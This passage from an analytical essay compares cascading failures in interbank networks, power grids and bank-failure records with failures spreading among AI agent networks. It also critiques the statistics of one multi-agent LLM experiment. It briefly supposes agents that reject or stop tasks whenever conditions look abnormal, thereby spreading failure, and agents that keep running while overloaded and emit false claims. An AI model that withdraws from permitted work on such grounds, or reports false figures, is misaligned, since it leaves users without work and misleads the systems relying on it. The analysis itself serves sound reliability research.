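B has failed even though its own investments lost nothing. A's loss of 36 has wiped out the 6 that A and B each had to spare, and C bears the remaining 24. The defaults passed the loss on without adding to it, whereas in practice they do add to it, because bankruptcy has costs. Glasserman and Young (2016) point out in their survey, *Contagion in Financial Networks*, that the original model leaves these costs out.

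The interbank model should apply well to trading agents that owe one another money, for example for data or computing time, because a debt between two agents works like a debt between two banks. It applies badly to messages, because creditors split a loss between them but agents copy an error in full. Work that agents owe one another also differs from money, because a partial repayment keeps its share of the value, while 70 per cent of a data file may be useless.

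In *Contagion in Financial Networks*, Gai and Kapadia (2008) assume the harsher case, in which a failed bank repays nothing to other banks. They also include the dilution from Watts's model. In their main example, each bank's loans to other banks make up 20% of its assets and are split equally among its borrowers. Its capital, which absorbs losses, equals 4% of its assets. If one of its j borrowers defaults, the bank loses 20%/j of its assets, and it fails if this is more than 4%. It therefore fails if it has fewer than five borrowers. With exactly five, it loses 4% and just survives.

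They simulated 1,000 such banks with random links, made one bank fail, and repeated this 1,000 times for each average number of links. They counted a run as contagion only if more than 5% of the banks failed. With an average of three to four links per bank, the probability of contagion reached about 0.8. With an average of more than eight, contagion occurred in at most five of every 1,000 runs, but whenever it occurred, all the banks failed.

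At eight links, their model implies a branching ratio of only 0.34. But a bank with two failed borrowers needs at least ten borrowers in total to survive, and one with three needs at least fifteen, so a few early failures can still start a cascade if the failed banks borrowed from the same lenders. The safety margin is also thinner than 0.34 suggests, because if a recession cut every bank's capital from 4% to 3%, banks with five or six borrowers would become vulnerable too, and the ratio at eight links would rise to 1.53. In *Contagion in financial networks*, Gai and Kapadia (2010) concluded that the financial system's resistance to fairly large shocks before 2007 was not a reliable guide to its future resistance.

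*Heterogeneity, correlations and financial contagion* (2011) extended the model to banks that differ in size and number of links, as real banks do. When banks had unequal numbers of links, the system was safer if a random bank failed but more fragile if the best-connected banks did, as in Watts's model. Unequal assets made contagion more likely even after random failures. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025) also treats equal banks with random links as a poor description of real interbank networks. Agent networks seem likely to be uneven too, since one orchestrating agent often deals with all the others.

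An agent that depends on several suppliers and has some spare budget or time in case one fails to deliver is in a similar position to one of these banks. But Gai and Kapadia keep the links fixed during a crisis because contagion moves too fast for banks to react, whereas an agent might find another supplier in seconds. Switching would stop some cascades, but it would also send a rush of orders to the suppliers still working.

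### Small and large shocks

In these simulations, the initial failure was always the same size. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi varied its size in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015) and found that the best pattern of links depends on it. Each of their n banks earns a in a normal period and owes v to outsiders, such as depositors, who must be paid before other banks. This leaves each bank a surplus of a − v. One bank then earns ε less than usual. The critical value of ε is n(a − v), the surplus of the whole system.

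The example has ten banks that each earn 100 and owe 95 to outsiders, so their total surplus is 50. The debts between the banks are large enough to pass on any loss. In a ring, each bank owes all its interbank debt to the next one. In the complete network, each bank owes equal amounts to all nine others. In the last row of the table, the banks form two unconnected groups of five, and each bank is linked to the other four in its group.

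| Pattern of links | Banks that fail after a shock of 40 | Banks that fail after a shock of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 7 | 10 |
| Complete network | 1 | 10 |
| Two separate groups | 5 | 5 |

After a shock of 40, the bank that is hit uses up its surplus of 5 and passes on a loss of 35. In the complete network, each of the other nine banks loses about 3.9, less than its surplus of 5. In the ring, one bank takes the whole 35, absorbs 5 and passes on 30, and so on until the loss runs out. After a shock of 60, each bank in the complete network loses more than it can absorb. Separate groups now do best, because depositors in the affected group take most of the loss and the other group loses nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that the complete network is the safest and the ring the most fragile for shocks below the critical value, while above it the two are equally bad and weakly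 linked groups are safer.

Dense links protect banks only if a loss gets smaller when more banks share it. Agents can share money or workload in the same way, so pooling a budget across many agents should reduce frequent small problems at the risk of a rare total failure. Links between agents don't reduce the harm from false figures unless the agents compare sources, and separating the agents into groups helps against small errors as well as large ones.

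### Rerouted work

When a component stops, others often have to take over its work, and they can be far away in the network. *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (Motter and Lai, 2002) gives a simple model of this. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest route, and a node's load is the number of routes that pass through it. Its capacity is (1 + α) times its initial load. If a node fails, the traffic that passed through it takes other routes, and any node pushed above its capacity fails too.

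One set of tests used networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few nodes had far more links than the rest. With 20% spare capacity, removing a single node with one of the highest loads affected more than 60% of the others. Even with 100% spare capacity, the largest connected part of the network shrank by over 20%. Removing a random node usually did little. In a network where every node had exactly three links, neither kind of removal caused a cascade, even with only 5% spare capacity.

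Counting links can miss the nodes whose failure causes large cascades. In a map of the western United States power grid, removing the nodes with the most links did not cause large cascades. But removing a single node with a very high load cut the largest connected part to less than half its size, even when every node had twice the capacity it needed.

This model resembles an agent system that reassigns a crashed agent's tasks. In the simplest case, n agents share the work equally, and when one crashes, the load on each of the others rises by a factor of n/(n − 1). If each agent can handle 20% more than its usual load, a group of five collapses after any single crash, while a group of six survives with no capacity to spare. A larger group can still collapse if the work is uneven. Suppose one agent in a group of ten does three times as much as each of the others. If it crashes, the remaining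 nine each get a third more work, and all of them fail.

Agents have more ways to relieve an overload than power stations do. A developer can start extra copies of a model within seconds if the budget and the provider's usage limits allow, and most tasks can wait in a queue. But rerouting in the power-grid model never creates additional work, whereas an agent that gets no answer may send its request again several times. An overloaded agent may also keep running and make more mistakes instead of stopping. The overload then produces false claims, which spread as in Watts's model or an epidemic.

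In a follow-up, *Cascade control and defense in complex networks*, Motter found that shutting down selected additional nodes and links right after the first failure greatly reduced the final damage. An extra failure in this model can also remove load, whereas in the models of debts or false claims it could only add to the problem.

### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models this with two random networks in which each node depends on one partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. Removing nodes from one network stops their partners in the other, which cuts off more nodes there. The partners of those nodes then stop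 too, and the failures go back and forth until no more nodes fail.

Two interdependent networks break down much sooner than one. If the nodes have four links on average, a single random network keeps a large connected core until 75% of its nodes are gone, while an interdependent pair loses its core after a random loss of just 39%. Right before that point about 31% of the pair's nodes still work, and right after it practically none do, whereas the core of a single network shrinks gradually to nothing. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) treats this abrupt collapse as the mark of interdependence. In a finite system near the threshold, outcomes would probably fall into two separate groups, partial survival and near-total collapse, rather than follow a power law.

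Well-connected hubs help a single network stay connected when random nodes fail, but this advantage disappears when two networks depend on each other. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, and if that node is cut off, the hub fails too. Buldyrev and colleagues found that the more unevenly the links were distributed, the fewer random failures the pair could survive.

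Something similar could arise if AI agents ran the software services that other agents need. For example, coding agents might rely on a server that tests their code, while maintenance agents repair that server using code the coding agents supply. Two of the model's assumptions look too severe for this case. The model gives each node exactly one partner and no substitute, but a real agent may have a second server or a saved copy of what it needs. The model also assumes that a node stops as soon as it loses contact with the main network, but two agents cut off from all the others can often finish the job they were doing. Meanwhile, they receive no corrections from outside, so they may keep using a figure that the rest of the network has already withdrawn.

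## What blackout and bank-failure records show

Comparing agent networks with power grids makes sense only if grid failures are heavy-tailed for reasons that agent networks might share. The most studied evidence comes from North America, where the industry body NERC (the North American Electric Reliability Council, later Corporation) published records of large blackouts going back to 1984.

### The North American record

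*Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2004) analysed the 427 blackouts that NERC listed from 1984 to 1998, about one every 13 days. It measured size as energy not delivered, power lost and customers cut off, and the distributions of all three had tails that looked like power laws. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (Hartmann, Deng and colleagues, 2023) put the exponents from such early studies between about 1.3 and 2.0. But the 2004 estimates came from binned histograms, which can give badly wrong exponents.

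Clauset and colleagues applied their stricter test to 211 US blackouts from 1984 to 2002, measured by the number of customers cut off. They fitted a power law to the only 59 blackouts above a lower cutoff of 230,000 customers and got an exponent of 2.3 ± 0.3. The power law passed the goodness-of-fit test easily (p = 0.62). A log-normal fitted slightly better, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.68), so neither could be ruled out. Blackouts were also one of only three data sets, out of 24, for which they could not confidently rule out an exponential (p = 0.23). An exponential does not have a heavy tail, so this evidence alone does not establish that blackout sizes have one.

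Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009), in *Large Blackouts in North America*, used more data, from 1984 to 2006. They merged duplicate reports (the blackout of August 2003 accounted for six) and adjusted sizes for growth in demand and population. For blackouts above about 1,000 MW, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor, the power-law exponent was 2.2. They compared the power law with a Weibull distribution and judged the power law far superior, but at the 1,000 MW cutoff the Weibull also passed its goodness-of-fit test (p = 0.19). They did not try a log-normal. A Weibull is exponential when its shape parameter is 1 and heavy-tailed when it is below 1, and the fitted value was 0.64. The longer record therefore supports a heavy tail, but not necessarily a power law.

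In *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016) used NERC data for the same years, corrected the sizes of four large western blackouts, and fitted the eastern and western grids separately. The table gives all exponents in the density form.

| Analysis | Size measure | Lower cutoff | Events in tail | Exponent | Goodness of fit (p) |
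|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset and colleagues, US, 1984–2002 | Customers | 230,000 | 59 | 2.3 | 0.62 |
| Carreras and colleagues (2016), North America | Customers | 90,000 | 252 | 1.82 | 0.59 |
| Same, North America | Power lost | 850 MW | 123 | 2.16 | 0.45 |
| Same, western grid | Power lost | 260 MW | 102 | 1.98 | 0.68 |
| Same, eastern grid | Power lost | 245 MW | 204 | 1.82 | 0.04 |
| Nesti and colleagues, US, 2002–2018 | Customers | 140,000 | 448 | 2.31 | 0.32 |

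The power-law fit to the eastern grid's blackouts fails the goodness-of-fit test at the usual threshold of 0.1. Carreras and his co-authors attribute this to a shortage of large blackouts. But the eastern series has more tail events than the western one, and a power law normally passes more easily when the sample is small.

The exponents fall on both sides of 2, below which a pure power law has an infinite mean. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of lower cutoff. In the customer data that Hines and colleagues used, the exponent was 1.7 with a cutoff of 50,000 customers, 1.9 with 100,000 and 2.1 with 291,000. A pure power law would give the same exponent at every cutoff. A log-normal or a truncated power law would steepen like this, and some truncation is inevitable because no blackout can exceed the whole grid.

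The share of total damage that comes from a few large events matters more for managing risk than the exact form of the distribution. The western grid had about five blackouts above 100 MW a year, with a mean size of roughly 1,500 MW. When Carreras and colleagues resampled the record, the average for a single year came within 500 MW of that mean only 15% of the time, and a ten-year average did so only slightly more than half the time. The roughly one quarter of these blackouts that exceeded 1,000 MW caused nearly three times as much damage as the rest combined if damage is proportional to power lost, and about twelve times as much if large blackouts also last longer, as Carreras and colleagues prefer to assume.

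Records from other countries look similar. Hartmann and colleagues list exponents of about 1.6 for New Zealand and Sweden, 1.7 for Norway and 1.8 for China. But for the European grid, *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) found only moderate support for a power law.

Recent work has extended the finding to the local networks that deliver power to homes. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (2025) found heavy-tailed costs in data from US utilities and proposes averaging the logarithm of the cost, because the ordinary average is unstable. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) found an approximate power law in the number of outages per event, although the evidence for it is a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers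 with SALEDI* (2026) extends its fitted line beyond the largest observed event, because its data are unlikely to include the largest possible blackout.

### Storms and cascades

A large blackout is not necessarily a cascade. A hurricane can bring down thousands of lines in one night without any of them causing another to fail, which makes it closer to a common-cause failure. Hines and colleagues list ten of the 15 largest North American blackouts from 1984 to 2006 as storms and five as cascades, one of which began with a solar flare. The five cascades account for 54% of the power lost in these 15 events, but more than half of the cascades' share came from the August 2003 blackout. The share of cascades among all blackouts is unknown, because many reports record the initial trigger, such as a lightning strike, but omit what followed.

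Storms don't fully account for the heavy tail, however. NERC attributed 212 of the 427 blackouts in the earlier series to weather, and when Carreras and colleagues removed those 212, the distribution of sizes hardly changed. Weather may start cascades that then develop like any others. Or the tail may come from something storms and cascades share, such as differences in how many people live in the places they hit.

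Counting failed transmission lines measures spread more directly. Ren and Dobson used nine years of records from a grid with about 200 lines in *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation* (2008), and Dobson developed the approach further in *Estimating the Propagation and Extent of Cascading Line Outages From Utility Data* (2012). The method groups outages that happen close together in time, estimates how many further outages each one leads to on average, and uses a branching process to predict the total.

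*Using historical utility outage data to compute overall transmission grid resilience* (2019) fitted a power law with exponent 2.56 to the number of lines lost per cascade, counting single outages as cascades of size one. Under that fit, 76% of cascades stop at one line and the mean is 1.8 lines. If every cascade began with a single outage, the branching ratio would be 1 − 1/1.8, or about 0.45. It would be lower if some cascades began with several outages at once.

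An average ratio of 0.45 is far below the critical value of 1. A branching process that kept this ratio throughout would lose 20 or more lines in only about one cascade in 4,000, whereas the fitted power law gives about one in 200. So either each outage triggers more new ones as a cascade goes on, or the grid is much more fragile on some days than on others. In an agent network, the ratio is therefore worth measuring separately for the later steps of long cascades and for different working conditions.

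Large cascades probably take time to build up. *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (2024) counted only lines that went out together within the short time that automatic protection acts, and found an exponent of 4.09. With that exponent, about one event in 3,500 involves ten or more lines, compared with one in 70 for the complete cascades in the 2019 study.

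Estimating the branching ratio also takes far less data than estimating the tail. Carreras and colleagues note that a large utility can measure average propagation from one year of outages, whereas estimating mean blackout size reliably takes decades. The same should be true of agent networks.

### Why blackout sizes are heavy-tailed

Carreras and colleagues proposed in 2004 that two opposing pressures cause the power grid to organize itself near a critical point, though not exactly at it. Demand grew by about 2% a year, which pushed lines and transformers closer to their limits and made cascades more likely. After each blackout, engineers reinforced the parts involved, which added margin until growth in demand used it up.

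Besides the heavy tail, the main evidence was that blackouts seemed to be related to earlier blackouts, even those in the distant past. The Hurst exponent measures this kind of relationship in a series of events. A value of 0.5 means there is none, and higher values mean that large events tend to follow large events. The exponent was about 0.6 for the blackouts and very similar for a simulated sandpile tuned to have avalanches as often as the grid had blackouts. The similarity is suggestive, but a system could match a sandpile on both the heavy tail and the Hurst exponent for other reasons.

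Weron and Simonsen disputed this account in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* (2006). In a 19-year series, they found that very long gaps between blackouts were more common than they would be under an exponential distribution, and that the number of blackouts varied with the season. Carreras and colleagues replied in 2016 that a slowly changing rate of random triggers explains the gaps, and that the timing of triggers is weak evidence about the state of the grid they hit.

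That reply seems right, but the longer series also weakened the positive evidence. The Hurst exponents were still about 0.6 in the east, but in the west they were 0.46 for power lost and 0.53 for customers, which is close to no memory. Yet the power law fits best in the western grid. If repairs and growing demand created the tail, the west should show more of the memory they produce.

Nesti and colleagues instead trace the heavy tail to city populations. In their model grid, an island that contains a very large city can be short of power roughly in proportion to that city's size. The exponents in US records were similar, at 2.37 for city populations and 2.31 for customers cut off, with margins of about 0.08. Most blackouts in their simulation of the German grid were also much simpler than a branching process would suggest. Nearly 98% involved a single disconnection when lines were moderately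 loaded, and 90% did when lines were heavily loaded.

The two accounts lead to different advice. If the grid organizes itself, an upgrade reduces blackouts until demand catches up. If the tail comes from city sizes, an upgrade makes large blackouts somewhat rarer but doesn't change the exponent. In that case, Nesti and colleagues suggest spending more on local generation and storage to help consumers get through a blackout.

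City sizes could explain why the tail looks the same with and without the weather-related blackouts, since storms and cascades both cut off cities. But the match between the exponents is weaker with earlier data and a lower cutoff, where the customer exponents in the 2016 analysis were only 1.8 to 1.9. City populations also can't directly explain a heavy tail in the number of *lines* lost, because each line counts as one however many people it serves. It seems likely that uneven populations account for much of the tail in customers, and that something about how failures spread accounts for the tail in lines.

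A third explanation is Carlson and Doyle's theory of optimized design, in which engineers protect well against common faults and leave the system exposed to rare ones. Hartmann and colleagues report that an early application of the theory to the western United States matched the power lost but not the number of customers affected. In newer data on failures of individual generators, lines and transformers, they found that random noise dominated the timing of failures, with traces of self-organization over longer periods. Optimized use of repair crews seemed a better explanation for how long the outages lasted. They conclude that nobody has yet fully explained where the power laws come from.

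The expectation that agent networks will organize themselves towards criticality "like power grids" therefore rests on an unproven claim about power grids. The account based on city sizes assumes much less about agents, because it only requires that a few of them serve most of the users.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, Europe's most severe in over 20 years, shows that a cascade can grow quickly through a mechanism that models of overloaded lines leave out. This account follows the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators.

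The cascade spread through high voltage. Voltage on a transmission grid depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power.

Voltage in Spain began to vary noticeably at 10:30. Later in the morning, power on the grid started to oscillate, and the Spanish and French operators took agreed measures that damped the oscillations. The measures also reduced the flow on the lines, which raised the voltage, although it stayed within limits. Operators had disconnected some shunt reactors when the oscillations pulled the voltage down, and reconnecting them manually took time. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected.

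Other defences were weak too. Many renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of voltage. Some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Spain also allowed its main 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Spain's higher limit left little margin before generators disconnected to protect themselves.

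| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants disconnect in Granada after a transformer trips | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants disconnect in Badajoz | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Solar and wind plants disconnect in five provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe | – |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect | – |

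Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose and more plants disconnected. Small rooftop solar units were also switching off, so local networks drew more power from the transmission grid. As a result, some transmission lines carried less power, which raised the voltage further. Until 12:33:18, all the disconnections were in Spain.

The first three events removed about 2,000 MW in 20 seconds. According to the trade site Digital Substation, Spain and Portugal together lost all 31,538 MW they were using at the time, and restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. A small area of southern France also lost power briefly, but the rest of Europe was unaffected.

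Automatic load shedding, which cuts off some customers to save the rest, started in both countries. It is meant to correct a shortage of generation, and ENTSO-E concludes that it could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage. It may have raised the voltage further, because cutting off customers reduces the flow on lines. The panel found no single root cause. Several of the contributing decisions were reasonable by themselves, and the one meant to calm the oscillations did so.

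Many of the plants that spread the failure were in working order but disconnected to protect their own equipment, some of them under settings that differed from the requirements. Agents could spread a failure in a similar way if each is programmed to stop work or reject a task when conditions look abnormal, because each withdrawal could make conditions look more abnormal to the others. A test that only tracks false information passing between agents would not detect this.

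### Bank failures

Losses from bank failures are also extremely uneven. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US deposits, recorded 25 bank failures in 2008, and one of those banks, Washington Mutual, held about four fifths of their combined assets. In 2010, 157 banks failed, with combined assets about a third of Washington Mutual's. Washington Mutual was a very big bank that made bad mortgage loans and then lost its depositors, so the size of its failure isn't evidence of a large cascade. Bank sizes are heavy-tailed, so failures that never spread would still produce heavy-tailed losses, much as uneven city populations can for blackouts.

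Researchers test whether bank failures would spread by taking the actual loans between banks, supposing that one bank fails, and calculating which of its creditors would lose more than their capital. *Interbank Exposures* (Furfine, 2003) used payment records from early 1998 to identify overnight loans between US banks. Even if creditors lost 40% of what they were owed, the failure of the most important bank would have brought down only a few others, which together held under 1% of the industry's assets.

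Simulating one bank failure at a time ignores the possibility that many banks get into trouble together. *Risk Assessment for Banking Systems* (Elsinger, Lehar and Summer, 2006) allowed for this by exposing all Austrian banks to the same movements in markets and the economy, then settling their debts with Eisenberg and Noe's method. Similar investments were a much more important source of joint failures than loans between banks. Contagion was rare but could destroy a large part of the banking system, as in Gai and Kapadia's simulations.

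Upper (2011) reviewed studies of this kind from many countries in *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets* and similarly concluded that contagion through loans is unlikely but could be very costly. He also warned that the simulations rest on strong assumptions. In particular, the simulated banks do not react, whereas real banks might stop lending or sell assets as soon as they saw trouble.

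Glasserman and Young (2015) explain in *How Likely Is Contagion in Financial Networks?* why the effect of direct loans tends to be small. Suppose a bank has outside assets of 100 and capital of 5, and owes 10% of its debts to other banks. Even if its outside assets become worthless, its capital absorbs the first 5, and the other banks bear at most 10% of the remaining 95, or 9.5. That is not enough to bring down two other banks with capital of 5 each, whatever the pattern of loans. In general, a bank with outside assets c and capital w that owes a share β of its debts to other banks can only topple a group of banks if

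β(c − w) ≥ the combined capital of the group

The bound leaves out bankruptcy costs and falling confidence, which Glasserman and Young consider more dangerous than the direct losses. It also doesn't apply to errors, which agents copy in full.

The US bank failures of 2023 fit this pattern. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic failed within two months of one another after rising interest rates reduced the value of assets that banks across the country held. They did not fail because they had lent to one another. Jiang, Matvos and colleagues (2023), in *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023*, estimated that bank assets had lost an average of 10% of their value, and that about one bank in ten had larger unrecognized losses than Silicon Valley Bank. The failed banks stood out for their heavy reliance on large, uninsured deposits.

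Some of the trouble probably spread, but through depositors rather than loans. Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner used payments data in *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (2024) to identify 22 banks that suffered runs in March 2023, far more than the number that failed. The runs tended to hit banks with weak finances, so it is hard to tell how much was panic spreading from the first failure and how much was depositors noticing the same weakness at many banks.

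### What made these records possible

Researchers could debate blackout exponents because they had decades of events recorded in the same units. US rules required companies to report any disturbance that cut off more than 300 MW or 50,000 customers. TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout* explains that the Iberian blackout was large enough to trigger a formal investigation under European rules. The expert panel's 49 members came from grid operators and regulators in many countries. Bank supervisors can likewise demand to know who has lent to whom.

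Even these records have large gaps. Reporting to NERC was mostly voluntary until 2007, and its list has nothing for most of 1998. Hines and colleagues found that 13% of the disturbances above 300 MW that companies had reported to the government between 2000 and 2006 were missing from NERC's list. Most of the missing disturbances were storms that hit a single utility. After more than 20 years of data, it is still unclear whether blackout sizes follow a power law or a log-normal distribution.

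Agent networks have no comparable public record. They have been in wide use for only a few years, their developers have no common unit for the size of a failure, and no general rule requires companies to disclose when one agent's mistake spreads to others. Collecting enough events should be easier than it was for power grids, because a company that runs thousands of agent tasks a day could log more cascades in a month than NERC did in two decades. But developers replace models so often that a long record may describe many different systems. A useful log would therefore record the network's version, which agent used whose output, and the size of each failure in at least two units, such as agents affected and money lost.

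## Experiments that measured cascade sizes in AI agents

An experimenter can run an agent network thousands of times and log every message, so cascades among AI agents should be much easier to study than blackouts. Venkatesh and Cui measured cascade sizes in networks of up to 512 agents in April 2026, and Song and Cai measured them in single agents in September. Both pairs found something like a power law with a cutoff. But neither pair measured how many other agents fail because one did, and several of Venkatesh and Cui's published figures are inconsistent with one another.

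### Coordination in networks of up to 512 agents

Venkatesh and Cui built networks of seven sizes, doubling from 8 to 512 agents, and gave them question-answering, reasoning, coding and planning tasks from four existing benchmarks. In the main experiment, every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They tested seven topologies, including a chain, a star around one central agent, and a network in which every agent could message every other. They ran each of about 400 tasks five times for every combination of size and topology, which gave roughly 98,000 runs of 20 steps each.

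Each piece of reasoning that an agent produces is a "claim". Other agents can revise a claim, contradict it, merge it with others or delegate a subtask. The logs record which earlier claims each new one builds on, so Venkatesh and Cui could follow actual links and did not have to infer cascades from timing. They measured size in five ways:

| Measure | What it counts | Events in tail | Exponent | Largest |
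|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation cascade | Events in the tree of subtasks below one delegation | 92,400 | 2.28 | 118 |
| Revision wave | Successive revisions of one claim | 134,300 | 2.41 | 74 |
| Contradiction burst | Agents that contradict the same claim | 56,200 | 2.16 | 83 |
| Merge | Claims that one step combines | 39,000 | 2.71 | 33 |
| Total effort | All events that descend from one starting claim | 123,400 | 2.22 | 1,320 |

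For all five measures, a truncated power law fitted better than a pure power law or a log-normal (p < 0.05). Venkatesh and Cui write that it also beat the exponential, but they give no figures for that comparison, which is needed to show whether the tail is heavy. The power-law range is also short. For total effort, the fitted tail starts at 8 events and the exponential cutoff is at 57, about seven times higher.

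The largest cascades grew with the network. The largest total-effort cascade was about 34 times bigger on average with 512 agents than with 8, but the largest merge was only about six times bigger. The experiment also gave larger networks more tasks (by its formula, 5 for 8 agents and 105 for 512), so the growth may come from the extra work as much as from the extra agents.

All of these sizes measure activity, not failures. A cascade of 500 events might be a network working through a hard problem. Venkatesh and Cui found that 68% of the runs with the most intense coordination failed. But GPT-4o-mini failed in 52% of runs overall, and a hard task could easily cause both a long argument and a wrong answer. In the failed high-intensity runs, agents contradicted one another more and merged fewer claims than in the successful ones. Prompting agents to merge claims when disagreements piled up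 raised success rates, so unresolved disagreement probably contributes to failure.

### Reinforcement as an explanation

Venkatesh and Cui think the heavy tail comes from reinforcement, in which agents prefer to build on claims that others have already built on. In their model, an agent chooses a claim that has x events behind it with probability proportional to x^β. Each chosen claim produces λ new claims on average. They suggest that λ is close to 1 and that limits on context, time and the number of agents cut off the largest cascades.

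Here λ is a branching ratio, and a critical branching process has an exponent of 3/2, not 2.22. With an exponent of 3/2, cascades at least ten times as big are about 3 times rarer, while with 2.22 they are about 17 times rarer. Unequal influence between claims could change the exponent, so the mismatch doesn't rule out a λ near 1. Venkatesh and Cui report no direct estimate of λ, although their logs would allow one.

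The reinforcement they measured also looks too weak to produce a power law. They estimated β at 0.16 for GPT-4o-mini. Reinforcement gives a power law when β is 1, because a claim's activity then grows exponentially with its age. At 0.16, activity grows only slightly faster than linearly. If ages follow an exponential distribution, sizes then follow a Weibull distribution with shape parameter 1 − β = 0.84. This is heavy-tailed by the strict definition but much closer to an exponential than to a power law. Differences between tasks or network sizes could have made the tail heavier.

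Venkatesh and Cui also describe the coordination as self-organizing. Their experiment can't test for self-organized criticality, because each run lasts 20 steps and the agents remember nothing from earlier runs, so no load can build up from one cascade to the next.

### Numbers that do not fit together

Venkatesh and Cui also give exponents for each combination of four measures, four kinds of task and four topologies, 64 in all. These are four of the 16 rows:

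| Measure and task | Chain | Star | Hierarchical | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation, coding | 2.46 | 2.30 | 2.36 | 2.16 |
| Revision, planning | 2.37 | 2.21 | 2.27 | 2.07 |
| Contradiction, reasoning | 2.22 | 2.06 | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| Merge, question answering | 3.07 | 2.91 | 2.97 | 2.77 |

In all 16 rows, the exponent is lower than the chain's by exactly 0.16 for the star, 0.10 for the hierarchical network and 0.30 for the mesh. Across tasks, the exponent for question answering is always 0.18 above that for coding, while reasoning is 0.12 below coding and planning is 0.22 below. For each measure, the average of the 16 exponents exactly equals the overall exponent. The four overall exponents and these six differences are therefore enough to reproduce the whole table.

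Sixty-four separate fits would not produce such regular differences between topologies. Even if every cascade were independent of the others, the exponents would have standard errors of about 0.015 to 0.035, so the differences should vary noticeably from row to row. Similarly, the exponent for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B is exactly 0.12 above the one for GPT-4o-mini in all four topologies and all four kinds of task.

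One possible innocent explanation is that Venkatesh and Cui smoothed their estimates with a statistical model that adds a fixed effect for each task and topology, then printed the model's output. But they don't mention doing this, and they describe the numbers as fitted exponents. Either way, the table doesn't provide 64 separate confirmations that the tail persists across tasks and topologies, although they use it that way. They also write that all the exponents are between 2 and 3, but the values in the table range from 1.82 to 3.07.

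The sample sizes are also inconsistent. The main results use 411,300 total-effort cascades and 255,300 contradiction bursts, but an appendix lists about 170,000 and about 320,000, respectively. The first count is lower in the appendix and the second is higher, so no single filtering step can account for both differences. The appendix's rows add up to about 1.3 million events, but it gives the total as more than 1.5 million.

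The most serious problem concerns the largest cascades. For total effort, the fitted distribution has an exponent of 2.22, a lower limit of 8 and a cutoff of 57. Under that fit, the chance that a cascade in the tail reaches 1,320 events is

P(X ≥ 1,320) = Σ_{x ≥ 1,320} x^(−2.22) e^(−x/57) / Σ_{x ≥ 8} x^(−2.22) e^(−x/57) ≈ 10^(−14)

Under the fitted distribution, the chance that any of the 123,400 cascades in the tail would be that large is about 1 in 700 million, and the largest should have had around 325 events. The mismatch is worse for the weakest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, whose fitted cutoff is 9 but whose largest cascade had 440 events.

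A single outlier could not explain this. Venkatesh and Cui report 1,203 different cascade sizes in the tail. There are only 493 whole numbers from 8 to 500, so at least 710 cascades had more than 500 events. Under the fitted distribution, the chance of even one cascade that large is only about 2%.

Pooling is the most likely explanation, because the data combine networks of 8 agents with networks of 512. If the cutoff grows with the network, a single curve could fit the many small cascades well and the few huge ones badly. Venkatesh and Cui's theory requires a growing cutoff, because they compare the growth of the largest cascade with a formula for pure power laws. With a fixed cutoff, the largest cascade would grow much more slowly than that formula predicts.

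But pooling can't fully explain the mismatch. A maximum-likelihood fit of a truncated power law always reproduces the data's average size and average logarithm of size. The published parameters imply an average size of about 16 events and an average logarithm of about 2.6. However, 123,400 cascades with 1,203 different sizes and an average of 16 events can't have an average logarithm above about 2.4. If the published cutoff and the published number of sizes describe the same cascades, as the matching exponent, lower limit and maximum suggest, they can't both be right.

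The model comparison has a similar problem. If the cutoff at 57 were real, the log-likelihood ratio in favour of the truncated power law over the pure one should be roughly 1,000 with this many cascades, but the reported ratio is 2.8. Venkatesh and Cui also don't report p-values from the standard goodness-of-fit test. Their Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances are 7 to 13 times the 5% significance threshold. With samples this large, though, a test will reject the fit even when the data depart from it only slightly and harmlessly.

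The paper doesn't link to any data or code, and nobody seems to have published a replication or reply. A few claims could plausibly attract most of the activity in a large agent network, but the paper's exponents and cutoffs shouldn't be used to predict how large a cascade could get until someone has checked them against the logs.

### Runs of errors in single agents

Song and Cai studied errors within a single agent during a long task. They reconstructed the task state implied by the agent's actions, such as which orders it had changed at a simulated retail service desk, and compared it with the true state after every step. They define an "avalanche" as an unbroken run of steps in which the error stays above a fixed threshold. Its size is the sum of the errors over those steps, so it measures how long and how badly one agent was wrong, not how far a mistake spread.

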